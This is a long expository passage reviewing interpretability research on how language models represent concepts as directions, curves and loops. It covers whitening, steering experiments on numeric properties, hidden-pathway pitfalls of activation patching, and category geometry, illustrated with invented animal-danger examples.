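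Cosine similarity predicts side effects much less well for behaviours such as refusing a request. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that it explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of five alternatives explained 23%. A basic obstacle is that steering towards one behaviour can change a second more than steering towards the second changes the first, while the cosine similarity of their directions is the same either way. Low similarity to the refusal direction was also not a reliable sign that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

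These results are a reason not to use the trend from the two studies of words to predict what happens in a whole conversation. They don't contradict those studies, which used questions about one word at a time, in a fixed form, and reported a trend across pairs of scales.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes subtracting the side effects of steering from its intended effect. For example, if a judge compares answers with and without steering towards danger and finds more emphasis on danger in 80% of cases and more emphasis on the other properties in an average of 65%, the net effect is 15 percentage points. Counting only the 80% would greatly overstate how precise the steering is.

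### Whether to remove the overlap

Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary independently to have perpendicular directions. They call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two. Training doesn't fix the angles between output vectors, so Park and colleagues choose a new way to measure them:

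⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. This is the same as whitening the vectors, a transformation that gives their cloud equal spread in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

For example, suppose output vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Let the kindness axis be (3, 1) and the beauty axis (3, −1). Both axes share the first coordinate, which is general goodness, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the axes become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

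The matrix also gives a direction for steering. Multiplying (3, 1) by C⁻¹ gives (1/3, 1). Adding this vector to the final hidden state raises the state's dot product with the kindness axis by 2 and leaves its dot product with the beauty axis unchanged.

Park and colleagues justify using C with an assumption about vocabulary. If we pick a word at random from the list of tokens, learning that it is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They note that this may not hold for words picked from running text, where separable concepts can still be correlated. The assumption still allows many ways of measuring angles, and they chose the simplest.

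They tested the method on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most were grammatical, such as singular and plural, or translations between languages, though one ran from small to big. Nearly all had a consistent direction, and most pairs of directions were almost perpendicular. The exceptions were among related verb forms and among language pairs. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because English–French and French–German both use the vectors of French words.

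Park and colleagues also steered the model by adding the male–female direction to its final hidden state. With the prompt "Long live the", this made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king". This shows that the directions can separate gender from capitalisation at the output. The experiment shows little about how the model works out an answer, because only the dot products with the output vectors remain after the final hidden state.

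Kozlowski and colleagues object that whitening removes meaning along with the overlap. When they whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20%, for example from 0.5 to 0.4. In the two-coordinate example, a word at (3, 0) describes something good in general. Whitening lowers its cosine similarity with kindness from 0.95 to 0.71, although people might well rate such a thing as kind.

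The fall in correlation is good evidence that whitened axes predict ratings less well. It is weaker evidence that the overlap carries the lost meaning, because whitening also stretches the directions in which words vary least, and these may contain mostly noise. One could isolate the overlap by leaving the embeddings unchanged and removing from the kindness axis only the part that lies along the beauty axis.

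The two groups also use axes for different purposes. Danger and strength are causally separable in Park and colleagues' sense, since a rattlesnake is dangerous without being strong, but people still associate the two. Removing the overlap between their axes can help a researcher change only the danger encoded in an animal's vector, but keeping it may help predict how people rate animals.

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* raises the more basic problem that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. It reports this for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random objects, and even for untrained output vectors. If a model had at least as many coordinates as tokens, whitening could make all its output vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have fewer, but random vectors in a space with 2,048 coordinates, like Gemma 2B's, already have a typical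 cosine similarity of only 0.02.

Right angles between two concepts' directions after whitening are poor evidence that a model represents the concepts separately. Park and colleagues' steering results are better evidence, because steering along a direction unrelated to gender would not have replaced "king" with "queen".

### Changing a year of birth

Steering a word's vector towards "beautiful" shows that a direction can affect an answer. A stronger test of whether a model uses a property would change the property's value gradually and check whether the answer changes to match. Numbers suit this test because the answer has a scale.

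In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 models for facts such as people's birth years and cities' populations. They took the hidden state at the last token of each name and looked for directions along which these states varied as closely as possible with the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. For birth year, seven directions together explained 91% of the variance in the 13B model's answers.

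They then added multiples of a single direction to the hidden states of 100 new names, over five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, but moving his hidden states further one way along the direction raised the 13B model's answer for his birth year to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. Moving them the other way lowered it to 1880.

The model's answers followed the direction of the push more reliably than its size. Without a push, the model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. A small push raised this to 10 million, and larger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model jumps to numbers common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world. They scored the results by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the answers, not the size of the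 jumps.

A property can be hard to read from a model's hidden states and still respond well to steering. Elevation was the hardest of the six main properties to read from the 13B model's hidden states, with only 43% of the variance explained. Yet steering it worked very well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the push and the answer, compared with 0.84 for year of birth.

Heinzerling and Inui's edits had large side effects. In the 7B model, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the property they meant to change and 0.53 for the others, compared with 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. Some side effects make sense, since a person born later should also die later. But the small gap in the 7B model suggests that the directions partly encode larger or smaller numbers in general. Moving a tiger's vector along a speed direction found this way might raise the model's estimate of its weight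 as well as its speed, so an experiment on speed should also measure changes in weight and, better still, in the number of legs.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use the same directions to compare two people. They asked questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, shifted the hidden state at the second name, and counted how many answers flipped between yes and no. In Llama 3 8B, shifts along the birth-year or death-year direction flipped clearly more answers than shifts along a random direction, but only in about the first half of the layers. The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

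Latitude gave a much weaker result. The model answered questions about it correctly only 56% of the time, so there may have been little reasoning to disrupt. Counting every changed answer may also overstate the effect. Making Messi younger should change answers only from "no" to "yes", and a change in the other direction would be evidence of confusion. Comparing with random directions is of limited help, because most of them may have little effect on the model.

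Other studies qualify the picture:

- *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025) could read a city's population from hidden states, but steering along the single population direction did not change the answers consistently. Replacing the whole state that represented the relation did.
- *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) looked at comparisons such as 110 cm with 1.2 m. Steering worked on the difference between the numbers and on the difference between the units. The models seem to combine these two cues instead of converting the lengths exactly.
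- *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared ways of finding a direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Directions from a linear classifier scored 0.35 for changing the answer as intended, and the study's own method 0.56. They spoiled 19% and 21% of correct answers about other concepts.

The comparison of lengths matters most for interpreting these experiments. A successful intervention shows that the model uses something that varies along the direction, but that something may not be the exact quantity the researcher had in mind.

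A probe may also detect a property that the model doesn't use. *Slot Machines* (2026) used prompts that list several people and their traits, such as "Alice is warm". Its probes suggested that Alice's trait was readable from the hidden states of the next person, Bob. Replacing Alice's hidden states changed the model's output about her, but replacing Bob's had almost no effect on it. In a text about a tiger and then a rattlesnake, a probe at "rattlesnake" might likewise detect the tiger's danger without the model using that information from there.

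### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an intervention can succeed through a part of the model that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Their method, activation patching, moves one example's vector along a direction v until its projection equals that of another example:

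patched hare = hare + (tiger · v − hare · v)v.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with the tiger at (4, 0) and the hare at (−4, 0). The first coordinate varies with danger, but no later part of the model uses it. Moving a vector along the second would make the model write "deadly", but that coordinate is zero for every animal. Neither coordinate affects the model's normal answers about danger.

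Now let v be (1, 1)/√2. The projections of the tiger and the hare onto v differ by 8/√2, so patching adds (4, 4) to the hare and gives (0, 4). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the model classifies the hare as deadly. A researcher might conclude that v is the model's danger direction, although it combines a coordinate that the model doesn't use with one that otherwise never varies.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in feed-forward networks, whose activations can vary in many ways without affecting the output. They consider hidden states less prone to the problem. Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact works even in layers that don't seem to store it. The same mechanism may explain this, because the edit can create a new route to the answer.

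Researchers disagree about how often interventions produce hidden states unlike any that occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often do. Some of the differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate hidden pathways.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, so that they could tell when an intervention relied on one. They made sure the pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, which covered subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

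Checking for an unusual hidden state at the point of intervention did not reliably identify interventions that relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, these interventions often produced hidden states closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did. Searching for a direction by training it to change the answer was especially risky. When a planted pathway used neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes from such searches on the pronoun task came mostly from the pathway.

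Liu and Chen's test keeps each neuron in later layers within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the researchers had excluded the directions most likely to be genuine from the search. The test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out hidden pathways of that kind.

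This objection applies less to Heinzerling and Inui's results than to many others, because they changed hidden states, not activations inside a feed-forward network, and chose directions that track the model's normal answers, not directions trained to change them. But shifting a hidden state until the model puts a town's population in the billions probably takes that state well outside its usual range, so the largest shifts are weaker evidence.

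An experiment on danger could reduce the risk by ending at a vector that a real animal might have. Moving the invented rattlesnake by −12 along the danger direction takes it from (1, 7, 2) to (−7, −1, −2), the vector for the harmless grass snake. If a real model uses its danger direction, a similar change should make the model less likely to warn people away from the snake, without making it describe a faster or larger animal.

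## When one straight line does not capture a property

Moving a rattlesnake's vector along a danger direction without changing its speed assumes that it has one level of danger and one speed. But a rattlesnake crawls slowly and strikes very fast, and a speed axis gives it a single number for both.

### Hard cases for speed and lethality

Suppose a model encodes travelling speed along one direction and striking speed along another, perpendicular to the first. People use "fast" and "slow" for both, so an axis built from these words probably mixes them. An axis that weights them equally ranks animals by the average of their travelling and striking speeds.

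| | Travelling | Striking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| rattlesnake | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| hare | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| manatee | −3 | −5 | −4 |

Averaging travelling and striking speed places the rattlesnake between the tiger and the hare, even though it travels more slowly than both and strikes faster than both. A second direction would fix this, and researchers could look for it by training one probe on animals' top speeds and another on how quickly they strike.

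Whether an animal is called "fast" also depends on what it is compared with. A black mamba is fast for a snake but slow compared with cats. Suppose that, on a scale of travelling speed, cats average 3, snakes average −3, and the mamba is at −1. If writers call the mamba "fast" because they compare it with other snakes, a single axis learned from their texts may place it above the tiger.

A weighted sum can still handle this case if only the zero point differs between categories. With the snake coordinate used earlier, which is 10 for snakes and 0 for other animals, the formula

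relative speed = speed + 0.6 × snake coordinate − 3

gives 2 for the mamba and 0 for both the rattlesnake and the tiger. But snakes may also differ less in speed than cats do, so that a difference of 1 means more among snakes. A weighted sum can't stretch the scale for snakes alone, so they would then need an axis of their own.

Lethality can mean either the chance that one attack kills or the number of people an animal kills in a year. The figures below are also invented.

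| | Chance that one attack kills | Attacks per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| rattlesnake | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| mosquito | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The mosquito ranks last by the chance of dying in an attack but first by deaths per year, so no single axis can rank the animals correctly on both. Two directions are enough if the model encodes logarithms. Deaths per year are the chance of dying times the number of attacks, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For the tiger, a chance of 1 in 10 and 1,000 attacks a year give 100 deaths, which in base-10 logarithms is −1 + 3 = 2. A model with one direction for the logarithm of the chance and another for the logarithm of the attacks therefore also has a direction for the logarithm of yearly deaths. If it encoded the plain numbers, it would have to multiply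 them, which a projection can't do.

### What "linear" claims

Using two directions for speed is consistent with the idea that models represent properties linearly. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that every concept has a single dimension from the claim that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Earlier definitions had combined the two. Linear behavior means that concepts combine by addition, as when danger, speed and size add up to the invented tiger, and that a stronger presence of a concept makes its part of the vector longer without changing its direction.

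Olah thinks the mathematical claim about addition and scaling matters more. Most interpretability methods could adapt to concepts with several dimensions, but if that claim were false, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a model's weights.

When a concept takes up several dimensions, a vector's angle can represent the concept's value and its length can represent how strongly the concept applies. Suppose danger takes up two coordinates, with the tiger at (0.8, 0.6), a badger at (1, 0) and the hare at (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, and a higher second coordinate means a more dangerous animal. A word to which danger doesn't apply, such as "parliament", is at (0, 0). "Badger" and "parliament" both have a second coordinate of 0, so the first coordinate is needed to distinguish a moderately dangerous animal from a word that isn't on the scale.

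In this arrangement, the second coordinate alone can understate an animal's danger when its vector is short. A tiger mentioned only in passing might be at (0.4, 0.3), half the usual length, which gives it the same second coordinate as a milder animal at (0.95, 0.3). Recovering the tiger's full danger requires dividing by the vector's length, which is not a linear operation.

Yao and colleagues go further and argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of different claims. Applied to danger, four of them are:

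| Version | What it claims about danger |
|---|---|
| displacement | going from a harmless animal to a similar but dangerous one always adds about the same vector |
| decoding | one weighted sum of coordinates recovers the danger of every animal |
| superposition | a hidden state is a sum of directions, and danger is one of them |
| subspace | danger may need a plane or a larger flat space instead of one direction |

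Yao and colleagues distinguish such claims by which changes to the vectors count as only a change of coordinates. A claim about displacement or decoding still holds when one coordinate is stretched, but a claim about cosine similarity doesn't. A claim about the length of a steering step doesn't hold even when all coordinates are scaled equally.

Stretching the vector space can turn a circle into an ellipse, so the claim that the days of the week lie on a loop in a plane is more robust than the claim that they lie on a circle. Stretching doesn't change whether a line is straight, so it is meaningful to ask whether danger lies along a straight line even if nobody knows the right way to measure angles.

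Researchers sometimes switch between claims within one study. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and others on how models refuse requests. Arditi's team added a vector, whose length affects the result, and also removed that vector's direction, regardless of its length. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims.

### Days and months

One axis clearly fails for the days of the week. It would put Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, although they are neighbours. A loop keeps all neighbours together:

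day d → (cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7)).

Going three days forward is then a turn of about 154 degrees, wherever one starts.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts that can't be split into separate single dimensions. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months as loops. They reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such loops to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Researchers disagree about how far models rely on these loops. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cite a study by Feucht and others in which Llama used base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

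Gupta and colleagues asked whether positions between two weekdays on the loop are meaningful. They moved a weekday's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B around the loop in equal steps. When they did this in layer 2, the later layers and the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The change was smoother when they did this in layer 28, close to the output.

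They then tested whether time of day might fill the gaps between days on the loop, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", the time turned the hidden state towards a neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" turned it about as much. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the loop, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

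Uncertainty about the day didn't produce hidden states at angles between the days either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the hidden state mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. This fits Olah's description well, with the angle representing the day and the length representing how definite the text is about it.

These results are evidence against a continuous loop for weekdays, but they may not apply to danger. There are only seven days, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that a concept with so few values is especially likely to form separate states. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Animals are also distinct items, but there are many of them, at many levels of danger, so positions between the hare and the tiger would be more useful to a model.

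### Properties on a curve

Danger is a scale with two ends, so there is no reason to expect its vectors to form a loop, but they could still lie on a curve. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose that the values of a concept correspond one to one with the directions of its vectors, and that small changes in value give small changes in direction. Under this proposal, a scale with two ends becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and separate categories become separate points.

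Their best example of a scale is the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each hidden state that concerned the year, and found that these parts formed a curve that bends through several dimensions. The years fell along it in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. They also found loops for colours and for dates of the year in the vectors that an OpenAI model produces for whole texts.

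Modell and colleagues point out that a model can gain from bending a scale that fits on a straight line, because each layer begins with weighted sums and the next layer can compute more from a bent scale. Suppose danger runs from −1 to 1 and the model stores each value z as (z, z²). The hare is at (−1, 1), the badger at (0, 0) and the tiger at (1, 1). The first coordinate still gives the danger, and 1 minus the second coordinate picks out moderately dangerous animals, with 1 for the badger and 0 for the hare and the tiger. No weighted sum of z alone could do that, because it can only rise or fall steadily along the scale.

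A linear probe would work perfectly on this curve, but steering in a straight line would not. The point halfway between the hare and the tiger is (0, 1), which is far from the badger. The first coordinate of this midpoint indicates medium danger, while the second indicates an animal at one of the extremes.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, describe a similar effect for a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. They steered a model's hidden states in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700. When the predictions averaged 500, they were too spread out. Steering along the curve instead kept the spread close to its original value. Moving the vector for "hare" halfway to "tiger" might likewise produce "either harmless or deadly" instead of "moderately dangerous".

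*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line for weekdays, months, letters and ages. The age questions had the form "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" The researchers averaged the hidden states in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for each possible answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the hidden state with points along this curve or along the straight line between two averages.

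When steered along the curve, the model moved through neighbouring values in order. When steered along the straight line, its probability jumped between distant values, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the values. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities deviated from those the model produces without steering. For ages, the total deviation was 5.2 along the curve and 13.5 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, the deviation was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line.

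The age task is the most relevant of these to danger, because ages form a scale with two ends. But the experiment took place near the output, where the hidden state almost directly determines the probabilities of the answers. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2 on the same weekday questions, the smooth transitions turned into steps. The curve for ages may therefore mainly reflect how the model spreads probability over neighbouring numbers, and danger has no comparable ordered set of answers.

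*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, where several of Wurgaft's co-authors work, gives two more examples. A small image model represents a car's position on a hilly track along a curve, although a single number is enough to describe that position. Another curve orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 entries with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", none of which mentions rhyme. If a model encodes danger along a curve, that would be another reason for a dictionary to have no entry for it.

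### Animals, snakes and lethal things

"Animal" poses a different problem because it has no opposite to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) defines its direction as one that, when added to the final hidden state, makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the direction. If "cat" had a higher dot product than "dog", adding the direction would raise the odds of "cat" relative to "dog".

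By the same reasoning, the vector for a category is perpendicular to the differences between vectors within that category. Suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "snake" is (2, 3, 0) and "cat" is (2, 0, 3). "Snake" minus "animal" is (0, 3, 0) and "snake" minus "cat" is (0, 3, -3), both of which are perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for several categories form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Three categories form a triangle.

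Park and colleagues tested this on the output vectors of Gemma 2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. Members of the category should then score 1 and other words 0. The members left out of the estimate scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. Shuffling the output vectors among the words removed the effect.

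Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2. It therefore made some animals more likely relative to others, but these effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

The right angles are more controversial, because whitening makes almost any two directions nearly perpendicular. But the right angle here is between "animal" and the difference "snake" minus "animal". If the "snake" and "animal" vectors were merely perpendicular and equally long, this difference would have a cosine similarity of −0.71 with "animal". The similarity is near 0 only if the "snake" vector includes the whole "animal" vector as a component.

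The snake vector could contain the animal vector simply because snake words are also animal words and enter both estimates. Park and colleagues therefore drew separate samples of words for each category. The right angles remained in the real vectors but not in the shuffled ones, which is good evidence that meaning plays a part. The polytopes are much weaker evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* found them for categories of random objects too, and explains that a few points in thousands of dimensions will almost always form the corners of such a shape.

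In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) represents each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", with a direction and a threshold. An animal has the attribute if its projection onto that direction is above the threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. In the invented vectors, "lethal snake" could require a danger projection above 0 and a snake coordinate above 5. The rattlesnake, with 6 and 10, meets both conditions. The tiger fails the snake condition, and the grass snake fails the danger condition.

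Xiong tested the idea on three models with about eight billion parameters each. For animals, the directions and thresholds recovered a table of attributes with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with about 0.45 for random directions. GPT-4o had filled in the table, so the scores measure agreement with another language model. The attributes also predicted which animal categories contain which others, with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.77.

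Combining concepts worked less convincingly. The intersection of "dog" and "wolf" should contain only things that are both, but the top results were "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier". For "horse" and "zebra", the top results were "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare".

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) replaces directions with regions. The region for "rattlesnake" is the set of final hidden states for which "rattlesnake" is the most likely next token. A flat boundary can always separate the regions of two tokens, but a category is a union of regions, and two unions may be so interleaved that no flat boundary separates them.

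The four proposals lead to different expectations for the three words:

| Proposal | "animal" | "snake" | "lethal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modell and colleagues | a separate point | another point, near related categories | a curve from harmless to deadly |
| Park and colleagues | the same score for every animal | "animal" plus a perpendicular part | the same score for every lethal thing |
| Xiong | above the thresholds of all attributes that animals share | the same, with further attributes such as having scales | above a single threshold |
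| Ma and Wolfinger | a union of animal words' regions | a smaller union inside it | a union of scattered regions, perhaps without a flat boundary |

Equal scores make sense for "animal", since a cat is no more an animal than a dog, but not for a graded property such as danger. Adding danger to a hidden state should favour "tiger" over "badger", and Park and colleagues' definition rules out that kind of shift for a category. Xiong's projections do vary above the threshold, but a yes-or-no table can't show whether a higher projection means that an animal is more lethal or that it is more clearly lethal.

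### When a straight line is good enough

None of these studies measured danger or speed. The studies of weekdays, months, hues and dates concern cycles, and those by Park and colleagues, Xiong, and Ma and Wolfinger concern category membership. The evidence that a scale with two ends can bend comes from studies of years, ages, the mean of a distribution, the car's position and rhyme.

Even if danger also follows a curve, projecting word vectors onto a straight line may still measure it well. As Modell and colleagues note, a linear probe needs only one coordinate that rises in proportion to the value, whatever the curve does in other dimensions. A successful probe therefore can't show that a scale is straight. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict days, months and years from hidden states, and compared the results with models'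 accuracy on questions about time. The relationship between probe results and accuracy was generally strongest for years, but the same result could occur if years lay on a curve.

Steering in a straight line is more accurate for small steps, because a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line across a 60-degree arc is up to 0.134 from the arc, compared with 0.015 for a 20-degree arc. A third of the distance gives about a ninth of the error. A straight step that makes a grass snake slightly more dangerous therefore stays much closer to the curve than one that turns a hare into a tiger.

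The best direction for a small change to a vector may also depend on where the vector starts. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama 3.2 1B for eight concepts, including power-seeking, sadness and rudeness. Following a curve instead of a straight line helped most where the curve bent most sharply. For danger, researchers could fit one direction to snakes and another to cats, then measure how well each ranks the other group. If each direction ranks the other group as well as its own, one direction is enough for both the rattlesnake and the tiger. Otherwise, each animal needs the direction fitted to its own group.
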